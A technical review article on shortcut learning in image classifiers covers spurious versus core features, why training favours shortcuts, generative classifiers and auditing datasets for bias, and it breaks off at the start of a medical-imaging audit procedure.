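# Shortcut learning in narrow image classifiers and generalisation in pretrained models

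## What a shortcut is, and what a test must separate

Shortcut learning occurs when a classifier learns a decision rule that works on test images resembling the training images but fails once some regularity of the training data changes. The regularity may be an object's usual background, its surface texture or a trace of the camera. The problem is easy to miss because classifiers are usually tested on images that share the regularities the rule depends on.

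An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. People collect and label images, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network until its outputs match as many of the labels as possible, so nobody writes the rule that links pixels to labels. ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark, has about 1.28 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes. A narrow classifier is a model that is trained from scratch on one such dataset and can only choose among its classes.

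To check that the rule works on new images, researchers usually split the dataset at random before training and keep one part back as a test set. Both parts then have the same sources and the same mixture of scenes, so the held-out part is an in-distribution (ID) test. This test catches memorisation, because a network that had only stored its training images would do badly on the test set.

It cannot choose between two rules that both fit the data. Let f and g be two decision rules and let P be the distribution that supplies training and test images alike. Their accuracies can differ by no more than the probability that they disagree:

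|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P( f(x) ≠ g(x) )

If every cow in the dataset stands on grass and no other animal does, "has the shape of a cow" and "has grass in it" agree on every image. The bound is then zero, and it would stay zero with a million more test images from the same source. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) attribute part of this problem to shuffling the data. The NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled it so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This made the two sets more alike, but removed the information about which properties of a digit hold from one writer to the next. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test restores a difference by using images that differ systematically from the training images.

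### Four sets of decision rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Most possible rules are useless, and those that label the training images correctly are called training solutions. Some training solutions fit accidents of the training images and fail on new ones, while the rest also pass the in-distribution (ID) test. Among the rules that pass the ID test, shortcuts fail the relevant out-of-distribution (OOD) tests and the intended solution passes them.

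In their toy example, a network must tell a star from a moon on a canvas 200 pixels square. The rule "call it a star if there is a white pixel" fails, because moons have white pixels too. But at least three rules work on the 4,000 training images. The network can go by shape. It can go by location, because the stars always appear in the top right or bottom left quarter and the moons in the other two. It can also count the white pixels, because the moons are smaller.

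The researchers trained a fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer receives every pixel. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images. They then tested it on 2,000 images in which stars and moons could appear anywhere, and accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, because the network had learned to classify by location. A convolutional network, which applied the same small filters across the whole image and averaged their responses over all positions, reached 100% on both sets. Both networks were trained on the same images, so the images alone did not determine which rule each network learned.

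The convolutional network could have got its perfect score by counting white pixels, because random placement rules out location as a cue but leaves the moons smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues point out that exposing this rule takes a test with random sizes. The inequality above applies to OOD tests as much as to ID tests, because a test separates only those rules that disagree on its images. The test images must also have a correct label. White noise is very different from photographs, but no label for it is correct, so a network's response to it cannot count as a failure to find the intended solution.

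### Core and spurious features

A core feature is a property of the image that belongs to the concept the label names, such as the shape of a cow. A spurious feature goes with the label in the training data without belonging to the concept. Arjovsky and colleagues offer a way to make the distinction measurable. They suppose that the data come from several environments, which may be places, cameras, hospitals or years, and they call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. For a feature s and a label y this gives

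s is spurious if p(y | s) in environment e ≠ p(y | s) in environment e′

for some pair of environments in which the classifier has to work. For a core feature the conditional probability stays put. (The comparison should hold the share of each class fixed, because a farm with more cows makes "cow" a better guess from any ambiguous cue.)

In their running example, a model must tell cows from camels. Green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. To complete the numbers, suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that 20% of the camels stand on grass in the first country and 10% in the second. The probability that an animal on grass is a cow is then 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so grass helps a model trained on the pooled pictures predict the label. In a third country, where only 10% of the cows but 90% of the camels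 stand on grass, the rule "grass means cow" is right 10% of the time.

"Spurious" does not mean weak. Arjovsky and colleagues construct a case in which X₁ causes Y and Y in turn causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²,  X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

The best linear predictor of Y from X₁ has a coefficient of 1 in every environment. The best linear predictor from X₂ has a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + ½), which changes with the environment, from 0.952 when σ² = 10 to 0.976 when σ² = 20. Yet at σ² = 10 the stable predictor has an error variance of 10 and the unstable one has an error variance just below 1, so the unstable predictor does much better on an ID test. Its error can grow without limit in an environment where something other than Y sets the value of X₂. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on the spurious feature and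 its test loss, which implies that such reliance can improve ID performance.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says the field still lacks a unified definition of a shortcut, and the choice of definition affects which cases count. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires that the spurious feature carry information about the label during training that the core feature lacks, and that it carry none in deployment. This fits a blurred photograph, where grass adds information to an uncertain outline. It does not fit the stars and moons, where the network used location even though shape already determines the label and location adds no information. The definition based on a change in p(y | s) does cover that case, since the probability of "star" given the top right corner drops from 1 to one half. *Navigating Shortcuts,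 Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly argues that a definition must allow for spurious correlations with a coefficient of one.

Statisticians use "spurious" in yet another sense, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The brightness of the night predicts the tidal range because both follow the phase of the moon, although neither affects the other. This correlation is spurious by the causal definition, but it may remain useful for prediction for centuries. Very few of the 65 papers they coded in the first round of their survey relied on causal definitions. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, was not one a human would use, or did harm. A test on new images can directly settle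 only the objection about generalisation.

### When grass is evidence

Grass is the standard example of a shortcut, but it is also real evidence of a cow, because cows graze. A person who sees a brown blur in a meadow is right to guess "cow". People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, though Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context impairs human judgments much less than those of image classifiers.

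Whether using grass counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what the classifier is for. If it counts cattle from a fixed camera above a single pasture, the relation between grass and cows will not change, so a rule that uses it will not fail for that reason, and removing the rule might reduce accuracy. The same rule is dangerous in a car that must brake for a cow on a road. The two cases have the same pixels and parameters but different sets of environments. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and Bell and Wang likewise make the choice of correlations depend on the developer's intent. Somebody therefore has to write down the intended environments before the test, or any failure can be excused afterwards as outside the intended use.

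Whether the background should change the answer depends on how clear the animal's shape is. With the figures for the first country, sand makes a camel four times as likely as a cow. If the visible shape favours "cow" by 1,000 to 1, and shape and background are independent within each class, the combined odds for a cow on sand are still 250 to 1. If the shape is so indistinct that it favours "cow" by only 2 to 1, the combined odds are 1 to 2 and the answer becomes "camel". A classifier can thus make sensible use of background and still recognise a clear cow on a beach. It is worrying if the background decides the answer even when the cow is plain to see.

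For these tests, a model has a reusable concept if its rule keeps working when the background, the style of depiction, the camera or the source of the images changes. This definition describes the model's behaviour under a particular range of changes. A model's concept of "cow" may work with a new camera but fail on pencil drawings. Stability across the available environments also does not guarantee stability elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a method that searches for predictors that remain optimal in every training environment, but *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which the method prefers an invariant predictor that generalises worse to new environments.

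### Failures with other causes

A model can misclassify an unfamiliar image without having learned a shortcut. Overfitting is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out, because an overfitted model also does badly on the in-distribution test. More images from the same source usually reduce overfitting, but they don't help against a shortcut that works on all of them.

Label noise means that some of the labels are wrong. Random errors lower the measured accuracy of every good rule, including the intended one, and changing the backgrounds does not remove them. Errors that follow a pattern are harder to deal with because a model can learn them. If the annotators labelled every cow in a desert "camel", an ID test labelled by the same annotators will count that mistake as correct. Someone has to look at the images again to find such errors.

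A model may also fail because of missing ability, meaning that it cannot extract the core feature at all. A low OOD score is compatible with both missing ability and a shortcut. A classifier that recognises the hospital on an X-ray, for example, may or may not also be able to detect pneumonia. Errors that follow the cue point to a shortcut, as when a model labels cows on sand as camels in particular but recognises the same cows on grass. If the model does equally badly with the cue present, absent or reversed, the cue does not explain its errors.

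### Pretrained models and three ways to use them

Since about 2021, many classifiers have started from a pretrained model, which learns from large and broad data before anyone chooses a task for it. The relevant part is the encoder, which turns an image into a vector of numbers called the image's representation. Two encoders serve here as examples of two ways to train without class labels.

CLIP, from the company OpenAI, learns from images with accompanying text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, using 500,000 search queries and at most 20,000 pairs for each. One encoder processes the images and another the texts, and both produce vectors in a shared space. Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each image i the model computes the similarity s_ij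 to every text j in the batch (the cosine of the angle between the vectors, multiplied by a learned scale), and training lowers the loss

−log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) )

which is small when the image lies much closer to its own text than to the others. A matching term does the same for each text against all the images. The objective rewards anything in the picture that helps to find the right caption, and that may include the pasture.

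DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) is self-supervised, meaning that its training signal comes entirely from images, with no text. The researchers assembled 142 million images by taking curated datasets, including ImageNet, and retrieving similar pictures from a pool of 1.2 billion web images. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Each receives a different crop of the same image and produces a probability distribution over a set of learned prototypes, p_s for the student and p_t for the teacher. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce −Σ p_t log p_s, so that the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output from a different crop. A second objective hides some patches of the image from the student, which must match the teacher's output for those patches. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's earlier ones.

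There are three common ways to turn such an encoder into a classifier:

- **Zero-shot classification** uses no labelled images of the task. The text encoder converts each class name, in a phrase such as "A photo of a cow", into a vector, and the class whose vector lies closest to the image wins. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% on ImageNet in this way, level with the original ResNet-50, a well-known narrow classifier, without any of its 1.28 million training examples. DINOv2 has no text encoder and so cannot do this by itself.
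- **A linear probe** leaves the encoder frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its representations. Oquab and colleagues report 86.5% on ImageNet for their largest model.
- **Fine-tuning** continues the training of the encoder's own weights on the labelled images of the task. The same model rose to 88.5%.

Radford and colleagues prefer linear probes to fine-tuning for judging what pretraining has achieved, although fine-tuning usually scores higher. Fine-tuning adapts the representation to the new dataset and can hide what the encoder failed to learn in pretraining, while a linear classifier has little room to do so. However, both methods learn from the task's labelled images and can pick up spurious features in them. A zero-shot classifier never trains on those images, so it should not exploit regularities found only in them. The CLIP researchers note in a footnote that it can still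 exploit spurious correlations that its pretraining data share with the test. For example, if cows stand on grass in the benchmark, they very probably also do so in 400 million captioned internet pictures.

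## Why training settles on a shortcut

If most cows in a dataset stand on grass, a classifier can use the grass to recognise them, but this alone does not explain why it would use the grass instead of the cow. In the simplest case, it does so because the grass predicts the training labels better than the cow's appearance does.

Suppose that two classes are equally common and that every image contains two cues. The core cue points to the correct class in 90% of the images and the spurious cue in 95%, and their errors are independent given the label. A cue with reliability p shifts the log-odds of a class by ln(p/(1 − p)):

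core cue: ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20

spurious cue: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

The most accurate rule adds the two cues' log-odds when the cues agree and subtracts the smaller from the larger when they disagree. The cues disagree on 14% of the images. On those images, the spurious cue's log-odds are larger by 0.75, so that cue is right 68% of the time. The most accurate rule therefore gives the spurious cue's answer on every image, and the core cue affects only the confidence of that answer.

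| Test images | Core cue alone | Best rule on the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 90% | 95% |
| Spurious cue made random | 90% | 50% |
| Spurious cue reversed | 90% | 5% |

If the spurious cue's reliability drops below 90%, the core cue determines the prediction instead. Adding a second, independent core cue with 90% reliability would also let the core cues outweigh the spurious one when they agree, because their combined weight would be 4.39.

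Networks learn shortcuts even when the core cue is always right, as one did with the stars and moons. The reasoning above doesn't explain this, because such a cue has infinite log-odds and should prevent shortcut learning. Networks also learn shortcuts from photographs of animals, though in most of them the animal is clearly visible and its shape is enough to determine the label. The rest of the explanation has to come from how networks learn.

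### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets from features of known complexity, which they define as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. Their simplest feature is a number between −1 and −0.1 for one class and between 0.1 and 1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes perfectly. In a "5-slab" feature, which also predicts the label perfectly, the classes alternate over five separate bands, so separating them takes four thresholds.

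To test which feature a trained network used, the researchers shuffled one feature's values among the test examples and left the others alone. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance. Shuffling all the slab features did not affect performance, even when there were 249 of them and only one linear feature. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the linear feature.

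The image version puts a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class pairs the digit zero with cars and the other pairs the digit one with trucks. Four standard convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and replacing the photograph with one from the other class had no effect. One of the four, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

In a further experiment, the linear feature was right for only 95% of the examples, while every 7-slab feature was right for all of them, so the best rule ignores the linear feature. The trained networks scored about 94 to 95% on the test set and about 50% when the linear feature was shuffled, and a search over learning rates and other training settings did not help. Their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, which is higher than the linear feature alone allows, so they must have fitted most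 of the exceptions in a way that did not generalise.

It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues conjecture the wider claim, including that spurious features tend to be the simple ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier evidence came from semi-synthetic data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. For example, nobody can count the linear pieces needed to recognise the shape of a cow.

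### The max-margin argument

Simplicity does not explain why training favours one of two equally simple cues. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2020) and Puli, Zhang and colleagues (*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, 2023) study this case with linear classifiers and a core cue that always predicts the correct label. Their explanation starts from the loss.

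Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let f(x) be the classifier's output. The margin y·f(x) is positive when the answer is correct. The usual loss for two classes is

log(1 + exp(−y·f(x)))

and it never reaches zero, so training goes on enlarging the margins after every training image has the right answer. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x that can separate the classes, earlier work had proved where this leads. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, approaches the direction of the max-margin solution. This is the smallest weight vector w, measured by its length ‖w‖, that gives every training image a margin of at least 1. A shortcut will therefore appear if using the spurious cue allows smaller weights.

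Nagarajan and colleagues first show a case in which it doesn't. Let the core cue equal y, and let the spurious cue equal B·y on most images and −B·y on a minority. The weights must then satisfy

w_core + B·w_spurious ≥ 1 on the majority

w_core − B·w_spurious ≥ 1 on the minority

and the smallest solution is w_core = 1 and w_spurious = 0. A single cow on sand would be enough to remove the shortcut, however strong the correlation. Real classifiers plainly do not behave like this. The example leaves out the variety of real images.

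On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more images. Let w_all be the smallest weights that classify the whole training set from core features, and w_min the smallest that do so for the minority. Since the minority is small, ‖w_min‖ is much less than ‖w_all‖. It then takes less weight to classify the majority with the spurious cue and to use core features just for the exceptions. For B = 1 they prove that

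1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_spurious ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1

If the ratio ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ is 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, so the classifier mislabels an image that had a margin of 1.

Puli and colleagues show that the exceptions need not teach the classifier anything about the core cue at all. Their input consists of the spurious cue multiplied by B, the core cue, and many dimensions of random noise that differ from image to image, like the incidental details of a photograph. To put numbers on their construction, take 1,000 training images of which 10 are exceptions, with B = 10 and 1,000 noise dimensions:

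1. Using the core cue alone takes a weight of 1, so the squared length of w is 1.
2. A weight of 0.3 on the spurious cue gives 990 images a margin of 3 and adds only 0.09 to the squared length. The 10 exceptions now have a margin of −3.
3. The classifier can repair the exceptions by memorising their noise. For each exception, multiply its noise vector by its label, then add up the 10 results and use 0.005 times the sum as the noise weights. This raises each exception's margin by about 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, to about 2.
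4. The noise of the other 990 images is unrelated to these weights, so their margins only shift at random, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The noise weights add 0.25 to the squared length.

The total is 0.34, and nearly every margin exceeds 1 even though the classifier doesn't use the core cue. Increasing the weights slightly to raise the remaining margins above 1 still leaves the total below 1. But a new cow on sand has different noise, so its margin will be around −3 and the classifier will get it wrong.

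Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the spurious cue than on the core cue when fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, the noise has enough dimensions and B is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. In their simulation, which used 1,000 examples, 300 dimensions and a spurious cue that was right 90% of the time, the classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data. When they reversed the correlation, it scored below 40%. On new examples, its accuracy was about 90% where the spurious cue matched the label and about 30% where it did not.

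They also tested a remedy that follows from the argument. A classifier that relies on the spurious cue has larger margins on the majority than on the exceptions, so a loss that favours equal margins should discourage that reliance. One such loss adds a penalty proportional to f(x)². The researchers compared four of these losses with the standard loss on worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of class and spurious feature. On Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, accuracy rose from 70.8% with the standard loss to between 75.9% and 80.5% with the others. On CelebA, where the label is a celebrity's hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, it rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, and the proof covers only linear classifiers. About a fifth of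 the worst group was still misclassified, so unequal margins are at most part of the cause in deep networks.

Models can also rely on a spurious cue because training stops after a practical amount of time. Even in simple cases where the max-margin solution ignores the cue, the first steps of gradient descent give it weight in proportion to how often it agrees with the label. Later steps remove this weight slowly because they shrink along with the loss. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the spurious contribution, relative to the core one, fades only as 1/ln t after t units of training time, so going from a thousand units to a million would only halve it. To isolate this effect, they copied the majority images until these outnumbered the minority by 10 to 1, which leaves the max-margin solution unchanged. Neural networks trained on the copied data still became more dependent on the spurious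 cue.

The max-margin argument and simplicity bias are separate explanations, and they conflict in Shah and colleagues' data. A network with the largest possible margin would combine the linear feature with the slabs, but the trained networks used only the linear feature and had a smaller margin.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, offer a more general way to predict which cue a network will use. They separate a cue's predictivity, which is how often it gives the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They made a cue more available by amplifying it and less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers. For each dataset they also computed the statistically best classifier, and counted a network as biased only to the extent that it relied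 on the spurious cue more than that classifier did.

When two cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the spurious cue was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the core cue, even when it was less predictive than the core cue, which was right 90% of the time. The bias grew with network depth. Linear models were relatively unbiased, which seems to contradict the shortcut that Puli and colleagues described in a linear model. The results probably differ because neither cue was perfect here and the data had no spare noise dimensions, so a linear model could not separate the classes by memorising the exceptions.

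Hermann and colleagues derive a formula for the trade-off between a cue's reliability and its amplification in a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero. Let a be a cue's amplification, and let μ be the distance of its class means from the decision boundary in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger a·μ. A reliability of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04, so the network becomes more sensitive to the less reliable cue once that cue is amplified about 1.24 times as much as the other. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the formula predicts the direction of the bias better than its size.

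A cue's availability in an image can depend simply on its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-18 on the pictures. The network relied more on the larger object, even when its colour was less predictive. In photographs, the background usually covers more of the image than the object does. On Waterbirds, reducing the visible area of the background or removing its colour improved recognition of birds on mismatched backgrounds. A classifier's shortcut is therefore likely to be a cue that covers many pixels, stands out strongly and needs little processing.

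Availability also depends on the network. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, planted artificial cues in images and compared several architectures. Convolutional networks trained at lower learning rates were less likely to rely entirely on the planted cue. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, almost entirely ignored the real features when given no information about the patches' positions.

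### Where in the network shortcuts arise

A network passes an image through a series of layers, and the last layer combines the resulting features into a score for each class. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They divided four architectures into six blocks each. They trained one copy of each architecture on clean data, where the spurious cue carried no information, and another on skewed data, where the cue nearly always matched the label. They also trained hybrids, which kept some blocks from one copy and trained the rest on the other kind of data. The cues were a digit watermarked on CIFAR-10 photographs, the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. All the tests used clean images. On Waterbirds, training on skewed data instead of clean data raised a ResNet-18's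 error from 2.1% to 18.2%.

In one hybrid, the earlier blocks came from the skewed copy and only the last layer learned from clean data. This removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error, so most of the information about the core feature was still present, and the skewed copy's own last layer had not been using it. In the opposite hybrid, the last layer learned from skewed data on top of clean features. This produced less than 1% of the extra error for watermarks and backgrounds, and up to 17.5% for gender. A skewed last layer did little harm unless the earlier layers had also learned to represent the spurious cue.

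The networks learned different shortcuts in different blocks. In a small vision transformer, the two blocks after the input layer accounted for about 80% of the effect for watermarks. For gender, the block just before the last layer accounted for 59 to 65% in all four architectures. No single block accounted for a whole shortcut. All of these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so they probably had useful core features before they saw the skewed data. A narrow classifier may have fewer such features to recover.

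### Generative classifiers

All the classifiers discussed so far are discriminative: they learn p(y | x), the probability of each label given the image. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether this objective causes shortcut learning. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the image given each class, and picks the class with the largest p(x | y)·p(y).

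By Bayes' rule, discriminative and generative classifiers give the same answer if both have the exact probabilities. In the example with 90% and 95% cues, an exact generative classifier would still weigh log-odds of 2.20 against 2.94 and score 5% once the spurious cue is reversed. Any advantage has to come from what the models learn from limited data. A discriminative network that already classifies most birds by their backgrounds has little loss left on those images, so it learns little more from them. A generative model has to account for the bird as well as the background, so it keeps learning about the bird from the same images.

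To classify photographs, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from images. Their program adds noise to the test image and has the model predict that noise once for each class. It repeats this with about 100 noise samples and chooses the class with the smallest average error. The discriminative image classifiers were ResNets. The researchers trained all the classifiers from scratch and chose settings by in-distribution (ID) accuracy, without using labels for the spurious feature.

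They used five benchmarks, which were Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17 (tissue slides, tested on slides from a new hospital), FMoW (satellite images, tested on later years and scored on the worst region) and CivilComments (toxic online comments, with language models instead of image models). In the table, "shifted" means worst-group or out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The middle column gives the best shifted result among standard training and three methods designed to reduce shortcuts.

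| Benchmark | Standard training, ID / shifted | Best discriminative, shifted | Generative, ID / shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% / 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% / 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% / 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative classifier has the best accuracy under distribution shift on all five datasets, but its lead on CelebA is only half a point, and on CivilComments it loses almost 11 points of in-distribution accuracy. The standard classifier's 32.2% on Waterbirds is far below the 70.8% in Puli and colleagues' experiments, so accuracies are comparable only within each study.

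Li and colleagues tested several other explanations. Larger ResNets did not do better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, they trained the same architecture to predict the text as well as the label, but its worst-group accuracy stayed at about 35%, against 61.4% for the generative version. Evidently, learning to model the input was not enough, and the classifier also had to decide by comparing p(x | y) across labels. The largest result, on Waterbirds, was weaker without the pretrained encoder that compressed images for the diffusion models. When the researchers substituted a simple compression method fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost twice the best discriminative score. On Camelyon17, the same substitution raised OOD accuracy from 90.8% to 93.8%.

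A linear example shows when the approach works. The core feature equals y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the spurious feature is B·y in 90% of cases and −B·y in the rest. When features are independent within each class, linear discriminant analysis, a classic generative method, weights each one by the difference between its class means divided by its within-class variance. The core feature gets a weight of 2/0.15² = 89. The spurious feature has class means of ±0.8B and a variance of 0.36B², so it contributes only ±4.4 to the output. Raising B does not change this contribution, because the feature's weight falls by the same factor, but it can increase the feature's influence on a max-margin classifier.

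The protection depends on the core feature being consistent. If its standard deviation rises to 0.6, the core weight drops to 5.6, close to the spurious contribution of 4.4, although the core feature alone would still classify about 95% of examples correctly. In simulations with this setting, linear discriminant analysis did worse than discriminative logistic regression both in and out of distribution. The diffusion version also needs about a hundred passes through a large network for each class, and Li and colleagues call its present computational demands "impractically high".

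## Auditing the dataset before trusting the score

A classifier can learn a shortcut only if its training images contain a spurious feature. Researchers can search for such features in the data alone, either before training a classifier or after someone else has published a high score for one.

### Guessing which dataset an image came from

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to name the dataset each image came from. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 object and scene datasets and fitted linear classifiers to simple descriptors, such as small thumbnails and histograms of edge directions. If all 12 datasets were fair samples of the visual world, a classifier could only guess and would be right 8% of the time. The best classifier was right 39% of the time, and its accuracy was still rising as the researchers added training images. Part of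 this is unsurprising, since some datasets collected street scenes and others single objects. But on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, a classifier still reached 61%, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with much larger collections intended for training general-purpose models. YFCC has 100 million photographs from Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned images from the internet, and DataComp has a billion images from a web crawl. A modern convolutional network, trained on a million images from each, identified which dataset new images came from 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. Across all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from six, the lowest accuracy was 62.8%, and 16 combinations exceeded 80%. Twenty people with a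 machine learning background, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

As a control, Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone. The network could memorise which image belonged to which set when there were few enough images, but its accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 33%, which is chance level. The 84.7% accuracy therefore reflects real differences between the collections.

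It is less clear what those differences are. Liu and He recoloured the images, blurred them, added noise or shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels, and retrained the network each time. Accuracy never fell below 68.4%, so they concluded that low-level traces such as compression were not the main cause. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, removed information more selectively. Their network scored 82.0% on the original images, 73.2% on object outlines, 69.8% on maps that kept only the type of object at each pixel, and 48.5% on each image's average colour. A language model reached 63.8% from one-sentence captions alone.

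Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the accuracy comes from image resolution. The collections store images at different typical sizes, and resizing them to fit the network leaves traces. The researchers tested trained networks on computer-generated textures with no objects in them. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, one network assigned 808 to DataComp. When the researchers shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 × 224, accuracy dropped from 84–87% to 68–72%, although this also discards fine detail in the original picture. They also sorted the images into three clusters by their DINOv2 representations, without using the dataset labels. The clusters matched the datasets only 47% of the time, and the researchers infer that the collections differ little in content.

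That inference seems too strong, because clustering finds the most prominent groups, which may be people and products rather than the source collections. A linear probe on the same representations identified the dataset 66.9% of the time. Resolution also doesn't easily explain the caption result. The collections most likely differ in both content and processing, and an auditor cannot tell from a high score alone which the network used.

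A classifier can identify the source of a medical image almost perfectly. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 frontal chest X-rays from each of four public collections, three American and one Spanish. They gave all the images the same file format and size, put no patient in both the training and test data, cropped the images to the lungs and covered the top corners, where machine markings tend to appear. A ResNet-50 still identified the collection 99.28% of the time, against 25% by chance. It reached 98.96% when the researchers blacked out everything except the lungs, the heart and the adjoining vessels, and 88.63% from the outlines of the organs alone. Thirteen random changes to brightness, sharpness and similar properties lowered the results only slightly.

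Even an identifiable source is not a shortcut if pneumonia is equally common in all four collections, because a pneumonia classifier then gains nothing by recognising the collection. Dataset identification also does not measure how much worse a classifier would perform on other datasets. Torralba and Efros tested this by training car classifiers on one dataset and applying them to others. Average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures with cars above the rest, fell from 53.4% to 27.5%.

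### Measuring association with the label

The source becomes useful to a classifier when the classes are unevenly spread over the sources. Suppose that a training set combines X-rays from two hospitals:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 10 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 90 |

Cramér's V measures the strength of such an association on a scale from 0 to 1. For each cell, let O be the observed count and E the count to expect if hospital and diagnosis were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total divided by the number of images n. Then

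χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √( χ² / (n · (k − 1)) )

where k is the number of rows or the number of columns, whichever is smaller. Here every E is 100 × 100/200 = 50 and every cell is off by 40, so each contributes 40²/50 = 32. The total is χ² = 128, and V = √(128/200) = 0.8. The rule "hospital A means pneumonia" is right for 90% of these images without any knowledge of lungs.

An auditor can compute V in seconds for every attribute in the records, but an attribute with a low V can still be a shortcut. If 10 images out of 1,000 carry a watermark and all 10 belong to the same one of two equally common classes, V is only 0.1, yet the watermark predicts the label perfectly wherever it appears. A high V can also arise by chance when an attribute has many categories. With 200 images from 50 scanners and two equally common classes, V is about √(49/200) ≈ 0.5 even if scanner and label are unrelated.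 Shuffling the labels and recomputing V shows how large a value to expect by chance.

Even a reliable, high V does not mean an attribute is spurious. A patient's age may correlate with melanoma for sound medical reasons. A high V also does not mean a classifier could detect the attribute in the image. The day of the week on which a clinic sees its urgent cases may predict the diagnosis without affecting the image.

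### Utility and detectability

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, combine both questions in a procedure called G-AUDIT. It assigns each attribute a utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and a detectability, which is how well a network can read the attribute from the image. These are close to the predictivity and availability that Hermann and colleagues used to explain which cue a network prefers. The procedure runs as follows:

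1. The auditor lists the recorded attributes, including properties of the image file and the equipment as well as those of the patient.
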